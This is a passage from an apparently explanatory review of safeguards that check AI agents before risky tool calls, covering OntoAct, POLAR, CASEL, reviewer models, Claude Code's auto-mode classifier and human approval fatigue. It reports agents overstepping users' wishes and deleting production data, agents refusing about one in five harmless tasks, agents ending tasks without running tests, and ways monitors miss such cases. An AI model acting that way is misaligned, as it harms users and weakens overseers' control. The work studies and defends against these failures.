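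|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 28 | 78.6% | 64.3% | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| Medium | 36 | 83.3% | 66.7% | 2.4 | 11.9 |
| Large | 40 | 90.0% | 65.0% | 1.6 | 17.8 |

OntoAct also improved with stronger models. With GPT-5.6 Terra, it repaired every fault in the medium factories and made 0.44 failed repairs per case. The other methods also repaired more faults with reasoning or the stronger model, but they still made 7.9 to 13.7 failed repairs per case.

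The factory results don't isolate the effect of the checks, because OntoAct also came up with better explanations. The real fault was among its candidates in 32 of the 36 medium cases, compared with 24 for IfR. A separate analysis in Mars, a survival game with altered rules, comes closer to isolating the effect because it covered only resource requirements that both systems had learned correctly. With OntoAct, 70 of the agent's 245 initial proposals broke one of these requirements, and the program redirected all 70 before they ran. IfR ran 20 commands, out of 107, that broke requirements it had already written down, which suggests that writing a rule down isn't enough to make an agent follow it.

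To use OntoAct, developers have to write the vocabulary, the permitted forms of rules, and the translation from raw output into readings. They have to write the translation carefully because, for example, a stock level that stays at zero doesn't show that nothing is arriving. The machine could be using material as fast as it comes in. A version for PocketOS would have needed types for volumes, environments and tokens. It would also have needed a relation between each volume and the services that use it, and a way to read that relation from the host.

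Two of OntoAct's settings would be too loose for deleting data. Outside repairs, only a violated condition or a prohibition blocks an action, so an action can go ahead when a reading is missing. In the factory test, the model could make only two proposals per turn. The system then passed the last one, with the program's verdict, to the part that executes commands. For a permanent deletion, an unknown precondition should block the call, and running out of proposals should end the attempt.

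Rules can also be too strict. NeSyC, another system with rules that a program checks, repaired nothing in the factory test. In Mars, it learned conditions so restrictive that its agent kept waiting.

### Looking for a way back: POLAR

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) checks one precondition, that the agent could undo the action. Someone describes each tool that changes data, using five types of entry. Before a tool call, a program searches these descriptions for a sequence of steps that would reverse the call, and scores each step.

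| What the description states | Score of the step |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the action. | The author's confidence, w, up to 1 |
| The action can be undone while a certain condition holds. | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool partly makes up for the action, at a cost. | w × (1 − cost) |
| The action uses up something irreplaceable. | 0 |
| The action has an effect outside the system, such as an email. | 0 |

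A sequence's score is that of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks the call if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no sequence. Suppose the author is 95% confident that a new booking makes up for a cancelled one. With a penalty of 0.1, the score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.855, and the cancellation can proceed. With a penalty of 0.2, the score is 0.76, and the program blocks the cancellation. POLAR takes the current state from the database and the calls that have already run, so the agent can't change the result by describing the situation wrongly.

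The tests ran six models on τ²-bench, a successor to tau-bench, in three customer service settings: airline, retail and telecom. POLAR raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting. It mostly helped weaker agents on airline tasks, where Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.351 to 0.462. But gpt-oss-120b's retail score fell from 0.455 to 0.213, and Qwen3.5-27B scored lower with POLAR in all three settings.

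Even the gains may not have come from searching for a way to undo each change. Kang and colleagues tried a version that recognized only exact reversals. The airline descriptions contain none, so this version blocked nearly every change. It still raised Qwen3-8B's score about as much as full POLAR did with its detailed descriptions, by 0.087 compared with 0.080 in the same set of tests.

POLAR blocked 1,745 calls, and nobody labelled which would have done harm. It blocked almost half because the tool had an effect outside the system. In retail, these included returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers are often entitled to request. The score also doesn't cover authorization, so a reversible action can still be something the user never wanted.

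The check depends on the descriptions being right. Kang and colleagues warn that POLAR can wrongly approve a call if the description's author lists a way to reverse the action but forgets to mark an irreversible effect. This could easily have happened with Railway. In April, a correct description of `volumeDelete` would have scored 0, but an author who had only used the dashboard would have seen the 48-hour undo period and might have given the API call a passing score.

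### Comparing a forecast with the result

A program can compare a forecast in the assessment with the result, as in the training method described earlier. For a permanent deletion, this comes too late to save the data. But if the agent has 20 volumes to delete, the program can limit the damage by stopping the agent after the first wrong forecast. The comparison also helps when the host allows time to undo the action.

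When an action's result doesn't match the agent's forecast, the agent should stop and investigate rather than try again. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a thread on Railway's help forum, meirelon saw that deleted volumes still appeared in the list and reported that the deletions had no effect. The deletions had worked, but the volumes were in their 48-hour undo period. The user had kept repeating the command, a mistake an agent could make much faster.

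### The unknown that nobody listed

A missing entry, unlike a false one, gives a reviewer nothing to check. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that language models are poor at identifying what is missing from a document, and that they do worse when less is missing. Marking the gaps with placeholders helped substantially. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar problem in models that review clinical notes. A panel checked the errors these models reported and confirmed 32.2% of the wrong doses but only 6.1% of the omissions.

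*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared the two kinds of error. Models reviewed 240 answer keys, sometimes with two wrong answers added and sometimes with two right answers removed. They caught 71% to 86% of the added answers but only 10% to 15% of the removed ones. The largest model missed fewer of the removed answers, but only because it suggested many additions that didn't belong. These reviewers worked alone and without extra information. A stronger reviewer with a list of candidate answers narrowed the gap but still found wrong answers more easily than missing ones.

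If a form lists the preconditions for an action, a program can detect any line that the agent left blank, such as "other services that use this volume". OntoAct makes a similar check, rejecting any explanation that omits one of its rule's conditions. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in transcripts from a simulated customer support desk. A program with eight rules caught all 50 refunds that the agent had issued without checking whether the customer was eligible, and raised no false alarms on 100 correct transcripts.

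However, the program missed all 50 cases in which the agent had looked up the order twice and never read the refund policy, because no rule required the agent to read it. Mohammadi then wrote a rule that required every step in order. That rule caught all 50, but it flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original rules had passed. Requiring more steps catches more omissions, but it stops agents that have found another acceptable way to do the job.

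The overseer also has to know when to apply a list. A list for destructive commands would not have covered July's `prisma migrate diff`, which looked harmless. It would be safer to apply the list to any command that involves what needs protection. A program could hold any command that contains the live database's address until the agent has explained why the address is there.

Some unknowns will be on nobody's list. Reviewers are bad at spotting gaps, so a second model could write its own list of unknowns before it reads the agent's. Reviewers could then compare the two lists, which is easier. The second model might still overlook the same things as the agent, especially if the two had similar training. Accidents can also reveal unknowns to add. For example, "does another environment use this volume?" became an obvious entry only after someone lost a database in April.

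### What a second model misses

A model can interpret claims that a program can't, but what it catches depends heavily on its instructions. When Mohammadi told Qwen2.5-14B to check every step of a transcript, it flagged all 200 faults that left the agent's final reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct transcripts. It flagged only nine of another 50 transcripts, in which the fault was an invented promise at the end of the reply. An invented promise resembles an unsupported line in an assessment, so an overseer should have the reviewer check each line against the log instead of asking for a general verdict.

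A reviewer can also have a high detection rate without being able to tell faulty transcripts from correct ones. When the same model was given only the customer's request and the agent's reply, it flagged 34% to 76% of the faults in four categories, but it flagged the matching correct transcripts just as often. An 8-billion-parameter model caught 99% of all the faults but also flagged every correct transcript. Anyone testing a reviewer should therefore include a correct version of each faulty case. They should also repeat the test for each agent, because *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rate on one agent's transcripts may not hold for another's.

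The agent's own model is a poor choice of reviewer. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), models that reviewed their own answers rejected 35% of the correct ones and did not become significantly more accurate. Accuracy improved significantly only when the reviewer came from a different model family.

A reviewer's doubts must also be able to stop the action. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that took food and drink orders for real businesses. In one batch of 100 test conversations, people found 23 distinct defects, while the automatic gate failed none of the conversations. The judge model wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs across 220 conversations, but nobody had connected the notes to the gate. The model's scoring form also had no category for mistakes about the cart or the customer's confirmation, so the model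 filed 113 of 114 such notes under "brand voice".

A reviewer that can overrule an agent can also do damage. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) found that requiring evidence before the reviewer can overrule the agent reduces this damage, but also means the reviewer corrects fewer errors. For irreversible actions, it makes sense to let a reviewer pause the agent on doubt alone but require evidence before it substitutes its own action.

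### Should the reviewer read the assessment at all?

Anthropic has a strong reason not to show an overseer the agent's own text. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier, a model that decides whether each risky command can run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but neither the agent's own text nor the tool results. The agent's text might persuade the classifier to approve a bad command, and a tool result might contain planted instructions. Including both made the classifier worse at catching real cases in which the agent had gone too far.

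The drawback is that the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job it is trying to cancel or made it up. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, usually because it recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test with deliberately ambiguous requests, found a significantly higher miss rate, particularly because auto mode didn't check file edits.

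Anthropic later gave the classifier more facts about the environment, including whether a repository is public. Its miss rate on synthetic attacks from Apollo Research then fell from 12% to 7%. This suggests a compromise for written assessments, in which a program would check the agent's entries against the log and the host, then give the reviewer the verified facts and the open questions but not the agent's arguments. The program would use the assessment to find what to check, and the reviewer would not have to trust the agent's wording.

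### People who approve almost everything

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, up from 93% in its earlier report. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers caught it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

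Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default, and the testers weren't risking their own code. People might be more careful with a live database, and Anthropic still recommends that they review high-stakes production changes themselves. But the decline during a session is a bad sign for any system that asks a person to read an assessment before every call.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Some of those rejections were surely about taste rather than danger, but they show that users don't approve everything by reflex when they have something substantial to consider. A short assessment may get more attention than a bare command if it appears rarely and puts the unanswered question first.

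Sending more cases to a person can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this effect by treating human attention as limited. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 1,000 calls are dangerous. If a program sends a person 20 calls, including eight of the dangerous ones, and the person catches 90% of those, the person stops about seven. If the program instead sends 200 calls, including all 10 dangerous ones, and the person gets tired and catches only half of those, the person stops five. These figures are invented, but Anthropic's testers showed a similar decline.

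*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting how many cases each reviewer handles and planting cases with known errors to measure how many the reviewer catches. Some of the planted cases should be assessments that contain only true statements but omit the one question that matters, because reviewers are most likely to miss that error.

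## What does the step cost, and which actions justify it?

The effort of writing an assessment is trivial compared with the harm of losing a production database. But most of an agent's actions put nothing so valuable at risk, and an agent that wrote an assessment before opening each file would be slow and might make more mistakes.

### Tokens, interruptions, false stops and delay

The sample assessment for the PocketOS deletion is about 150 words long, or roughly 200 tokens. Agents in the AM-Bench tests used about 107,000 tokens per task, so one such assessment would add about 0.2%. The reasoning behind it can be much longer, and each lookup takes time.

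Interruptions take up a person's attention. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) estimated how often a cautious permission rule would interrupt people. They took recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from two benchmarks and counted the calls that would have needed approval under their rule. The 1,209 runs that contained no attack would have produced 1,904 approval requests, or about 1.6 per run. The agent had originally succeeded in 770 of those runs, only 119 of which would have finished without a request.

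An assessment can also stop work that should have gone ahead. For example, MOSAIC's prompt and refusal tool led two GPT models to refuse about one in five harmless tasks. The harm depends on the work. A developer who comes back from lunch to find an unanswered question from the agent has lost an hour, while a customer whose refund never arrives may complain or leave.

Researchers have measured delay less than the other drawbacks of writing an assessment. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, list waiting time among the drawbacks of planning but treat it as about zero, because their games pause until the agent moves. A live system keeps running while the agent writes. If a disk is filling up or an attacker is copying files, a one-minute delay may do more harm than the mistake the assessment would have prevented.

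### Agents that deliberate instead of acting

Extra thinking can also replace the checks an agent needs. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied about 4,000 runs in which 19 models tried to fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified. A grader model, which wasn't told whether the fix had worked, scored each run from 0 to 10 for how much the agent relied on its own reasoning when it should have looked for feedback.

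Some agents kept extending their plans without carrying them out. Some issued several dependent commands at once without checking whether the first had worked. Others ended the task based on a predicted result, without running the test. Models that scored higher on these behaviors fixed fewer bugs. But smaller models tended to score higher, so their weaker abilities may explain part of this correlation.

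The team reported that OpenAI's o1 fixed 29.1% of the bugs for $1,400 with high reasoning effort and 21.0% for $400 with low effort. The benchmark has 500 bugs, so the extra $1,000 paid for about 40 more fixes, or about $25 each. Running the low-effort agent three times and keeping the run with the lowest overthinking score fixed 30.3% for $1,200.

The average overthinking score was lower with high effort (2.4) than with low effort (2.8), even though high effort used more tokens. Letting o1 call tools through its built-in interface, instead of writing commands as text, lowered the score from 2.4 to 1.1 and raised the share of bugs fixed from 29.1% to 47.7%. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the interface alone explains such a large gain, because it helped much less on another benchmark.

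These models are now old, but later work describes the same general problem. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rises as reasoning gets longer, peaks, and then falls. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that models answering questions kept reasoning well after first reaching the correct answer.

A situation assessment could reduce overthinking if it prompts the agent to look things up, but if the agent can fill it in from its own reasoning, the assessment only adds more deliberation.

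### A break-even rule

An assessment pays for itself when the loss it prevents, on average, is larger than the cost of writing it plus the cost of the good actions it wrongly stops:

s·p·L > c + f·(1 − p)·D

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and s is the share of such errors that the assessment catches. The assessment costs c and wrongly stops a share f of correct actions, and each wrong stop costs D. The table applies the rule to two actions, using invented numbers.

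| | Permanent deletion | Read-only search |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the action is wrong (p) | 2% | 2% |
| Loss if it is wrong (L) | $5,000 | $0.05 |
| Share of errors caught (s) | 40% | 40% |
| Cost of the assessment (c) | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Share of correct actions wrongly stopped (f) | 5% | 5% |
| Cost of a wrong stop (D) | $10 | $10 |
| Average loss prevented | $40 | $0.0004 |
| Average cost | $0.59 | $0.59 |

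Writing an assessment before the deletion saves far more than it costs. Before the search, writing the text alone costs 250 times what the assessment saves. With the other numbers unchanged, the assessment breaks even when a mistake would cost about $74.

Nobody has measured s for written assessments, but the result for the deletion hardly depends on it. At these prices, the assessment would break even if it caught just one error in 170. It would not be worthwhile if it caught none, or if it caused new errors, which would make s negative. An assessment can cause errors, as in the file-management task described earlier, where a correct table of locks led agents to try to move more locked files.

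Urgency can reverse the result. Suppose a full disk has taken a shop offline, each minute offline costs $50, and the agent is about to delete files to free space. A one-minute assessment would then cost $50.10 instead of $0.10, which is more than the $40 it saves. The agent may be able to avoid this tradeoff by first taking a step it can undo, such as adding storage, and writing the assessment once the shop is back online.

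The rule compares assessing with going ahead, but the agent could also ask the user before every deletion. If asking costs $10 each time and the user catches every error, asking is worth $100 − $10 = $90 per deletion, compared with $39.41 for the assessment. If the user catches only 13.6% of errors, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers caught, asking is worth $3.60.

### CASEL: choosing how much scrutiny to apply

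*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a program that makes this kind of comparison for every tool call. The program estimates how likely the call is to be wrong and how much harm would follow. It can run the call directly, verify it, try it in a sandbox (a disposable copy of the system), ask the user what they meant, request approval, or refuse. Whether the action can be undone determines which options are available. For example, a sandbox is no use for a payment that the agent can't reverse.

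If the user's intent is clear and the evidence is fresh, CASEL picks the option with the lowest total cost J:

J = γ·p·h + λ·k + μ·q

Here p is the chance that the call is wrong, and h is the harm if it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. γ is the share of errors that the option misses, k is the computing it uses, and q is the burden it puts on people. The weights λ and μ set how much k and q matter compared with harm. In the simulation, running a call directly misses every error, verification misses 42%, a sandbox 15% and human approval 4%.

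The next table shows how the formula works with weights of 0.02 for computing and 0.015 for people. Each call is 20% likely to be wrong, and the harm values are invented.

| Call | Harm if wrong | Run directly | Verify | Sandbox | Ask for approval | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only search | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | – | – | Run directly |
| Reversible edit | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 | – | Sandbox |
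| Irreversible transfer | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.10 | – | 0.06 | Ask for approval |

A rule based only on uncertainty would treat these calls alike, since all three are equally likely to be wrong.

If people's time is given zero weight, an option is better than running the call directly when (1 − γ)·p·h is greater than λ·k. This is the break-even rule with 1 − γ in place of s and no term for false stops. CASEL penalizes every approval request, but its formula leaves out the chance that a reviewer rejects a good action.

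Zhang and colleagues tested CASEL in a simulation with no language model. They ran the simulation 20 times, each with 6,000 test runs of 20 actions. Of these actions, 58% were read-only, 28% reversible and 14% irreversible. They counted a test run as harmful if it contained a wrong action with a harm value of 0.45 or more. Each verification uses 1 unit of computing.

| Rule for choosing what to check | Harmful runs | Runs without any error | Computing cost per action | Actions sent to a person |
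|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 32.8% | 29.5% | 0 | 0% |
| Verify every action | 15.5% | 58.8% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Verify every change | 15.5% | 43.8% | 0.42 | 0% |
| Most uncertain actions first | 14.75% | 48.8% | 0.49 | 6.9% |
| Most harmful actions first | 4.4% | 43.5% | 0.49 | 13.8% |
| Highest uncertainty × harm first | 5.8% | 46.3% | 0.49 | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 47.0% | 0.49 | 8.7% |

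CASEL had less than half as many harmful runs as the rule based on uncertainty, with the same amount of computing. A rule that multiplies the chance of error by the harm had slightly fewer harmful runs than CASEL, even when Zhang and colleagues counted people's time against both rules. CASEL's main advantage over that rule is that it needs about 30% fewer approvals from people.

Ranking actions only by how much harm they could do, with no estimate of whether they were wrong, gave the fewest harmful runs. This is useful because people can list an action's possible consequences in advance, while an agent's confidence in its own action is often unreliable. However, the measure favours that rule because it counts only errors with serious consequences. The product rule had the lowest average harm per run, with CASEL close behind.

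The results depend heavily on how well each option catches errors, which Zhang and colleagues stress they assumed and did not measure. Human approval catches 96% of errors in the simulation, far more than the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers caught. When the researchers made every option half as effective, the share of CASEL's runs that were harmful rose to 21.0%, compared with 24.3% for the rule based on uncertainty.

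When CASEL was limited to verification, 15.5% of its runs were harmful, about the same as when every change was verified. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of CASEL's benefit comes from matching the check to whether an action is reversible. But the limited version also lost the sandbox and human approval, the two options they had assumed were most effective. A written assessment without an overseer is probably most like verification, so it might help much less than CASEL's headline result suggests.

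### Can the agent undo the action?

Both the break-even rule and CASEL require knowing how bad a mistake would be, which depends partly on whether someone can reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five reversibility classes. They labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy | Share of tools |
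|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Act | 62.1% |
| R1, restorable | A saved copy that the agent can restore itself, with no outsider having seen the change | Act, then tell the user | 5.8% |
| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget | 3.4% |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 7.3% |
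| R4, irreversible | Nothing can fully recall or make up for the effect | Never act without authorization | 21.5% |

The class depends on both the tool and the details of the call. Editing a private file can be R1 if the agent has saved a copy, while sending that file to a stranger is R4 even if the agent can delete the message. A tool without a label counts as R4 unless it comes with trusted information about its effects.

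The labels are drafts, and the limited review so far shows that they are hard to settle. Sufi, with help from an AI model, rated 148 of the tools and agreed with the draft label for 75. He chose a higher class for 67, often because the two ratings were based on different assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested some undo steps, and several failed in ways an agent could easily overlook. In one test, an agent edited a file, then someone else edited another paragraph of it. Restoring the agent's saved copy removed the agent's mistake but also erased the other person's work. In another, the agent created a database table and someone added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look as it had before the agent acted, but the other person's row was lost. Closing a browser tab with an unsaved draft was reversible in the tested versions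 of Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

An agent that answers yes to "Can the act be undone?" in an assessment should also name the saved copy, say who can restore it, and check that restoring it won't erase later work. After Railway introduced its 48-hour undo period, an agent could have answered yes before deleting a volume. But a production site would still be down until someone restored the data, and its customers might notice.

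### Every action, listed actions, or the agent's choice

A developer could require an assessment before every action, require one only before certain kinds of action, or let the agent decide when to write one.

There is little reason to assess every action. In the CASEL simulation, verifying every action cost more than twice as much as verifying only changes. It prevented no additional harmful runs, partly because the simulation was designed so that read-only actions can't cause serious harm. Verifying read-only actions did lead to more error-free runs, so a developer might still want to check important searches.

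Thinking at every step can also make an agent perform worse. Paglieri and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B write plans at fixed intervals, from every step to never, in a survival game called Crafter and in a navigation task. The model did best at intermediate intervals. When it planned at every step of the navigation task, it also turned back most often, probably because each new plan could overturn the last. They saw the same general pattern with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in TextWorld. Plans differ from assessments, but the result fits the earlier tests in which forcing agents to use a think tool before every step often hurt their performance.

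Training a model to choose when to plan worked better than telling it to. When Paglieri and colleagues told models to plan only when necessary, the models often planned at every step or never. For the training, they first had Llama-3.1-8B imitate 1,024 games that contained plans at varying intervals, then used reinforcement learning with a penalty for the tokens spent on plans. The trained model scored slightly higher than a model almost nine times its size that hadn't had this training (0.387 against 0.379), and it wrote 85% fewer tokens. Without the example games, reinforcement learning produced a worse agent when planning was allowed than when it wasn't.

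Higher token penalties led the agent to write fewer plans without much loss in performance, and Paglieri and colleagues suggest that it had learned to do some of the planning without writing it down. That is fine in a game, but an overseer can't read an assessment that the agent never wrote. The optional safety check in MOSAIC similarly nearly disappeared from one model. An agent that chooses for itself is also likely to skip the assessment when it needs it most, because it has mistaken a dangerous action for a safe one.

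The remaining option is to require an assessment for listed classes of action. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence that errors in actions that change something deserve special attention. They compared successful and failed runs on tau-bench and found that each additional deviation in such an action cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks. A 92% cut in the odds would lower an agent's chance of success from 80% (odds of 4 to 1) to about 24% (odds of 0.32 to 1). However, tau-bench scores agents largely on the final state of the records, so wrong changes were bound to matter a great deal.

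Requiring an assessment for tools labeled R3 or R4 in Waghmare and Sufi's draft would cover 154 of the 536 tools. To catch calls that look harmless but aren't, like the Prisma command in July, an assessment should also be required for unlisted tools and any command that touches a live database. The agent could write extra assessments when it is unsure, as long as it can't skip the required ones.

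A developer can then adjust the list using the break-even rule. A type of action can come off the list if people reject almost none of its assessments and its mistakes cost little. But a low rejection rate alone is a poor reason to take permanent deletions off the list, because if a wrong deletion costs $5,000, the assessment pays for itself even when only three deletions in 10,000 are wrong.

### What happened when hospitals required a checklist

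Surgeons have already tried a compulsory pause before an irreversible act, on a very large scale. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of a 19-item World Health Organization (WHO) checklist in eight hospitals around the world. Surgical teams confirmed the items aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient left the operating room. For example, they checked the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and the surgeon described any critical steps ahead.

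Deaths fell from 1.5% of the 3,733 patients treated before the checklist to 0.8% of the 3,955 treated after it, and complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Better use of antibiotics may be one reason. At the hospital with the largest improvement, the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical-site infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. But at another hospital, 94% of patients were already receiving all six of the safety measures that the researchers tracked, and complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Something else must have helped there, perhaps better communication or the Hawthorne effect, in which people do better work because they know someone is watching.

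The results were much weaker when a whole health system adopted checklists. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after each hospital introduced a checklist. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither change was statistically significant. The data are consistent with a fall of up to about a fifth in the odds of death, but not with anything like the halving in the earlier study.

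The Ontario hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, didn't believe this and wrote in an editorial, quoted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, that the checklist probably failed because "it was not actually used". Urbach and colleagues also thought poor adherence might explain the failure, and noted that the province had not required team training. They cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients whose teams had completed it, though those patients may also have been easier to treat.

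Later evidence is mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found that complications fell significantly in 10 of the 20 studies that measured them and deaths in 4 of 18. Many hospitals had introduced team training at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much effect the checklist had. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* includes a large Scottish study in which surgical deaths fell by 36.6% in relative terms, with no similar improvement among patients who didn't have surgery, but Scotland had introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety programme.

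A nurse can tick "site confirmed" on a surgical checklist without anyone speaking, just as an agent can fill in an assessment without running the lookups. But a surgical checklist gets people who know different things to talk to one another, while an agent writing alone has no colleague to correct it. The checklist also has the same items every time, because surgeons already know what commonly goes wrong, whereas an agent often has to work out for itself which unknowns matter. In other ways agents are easier to hold to the rule, because a program can refuse to run a command until the agent has written the assessment, and the tool log shows whether the agent made the lookups it cites.
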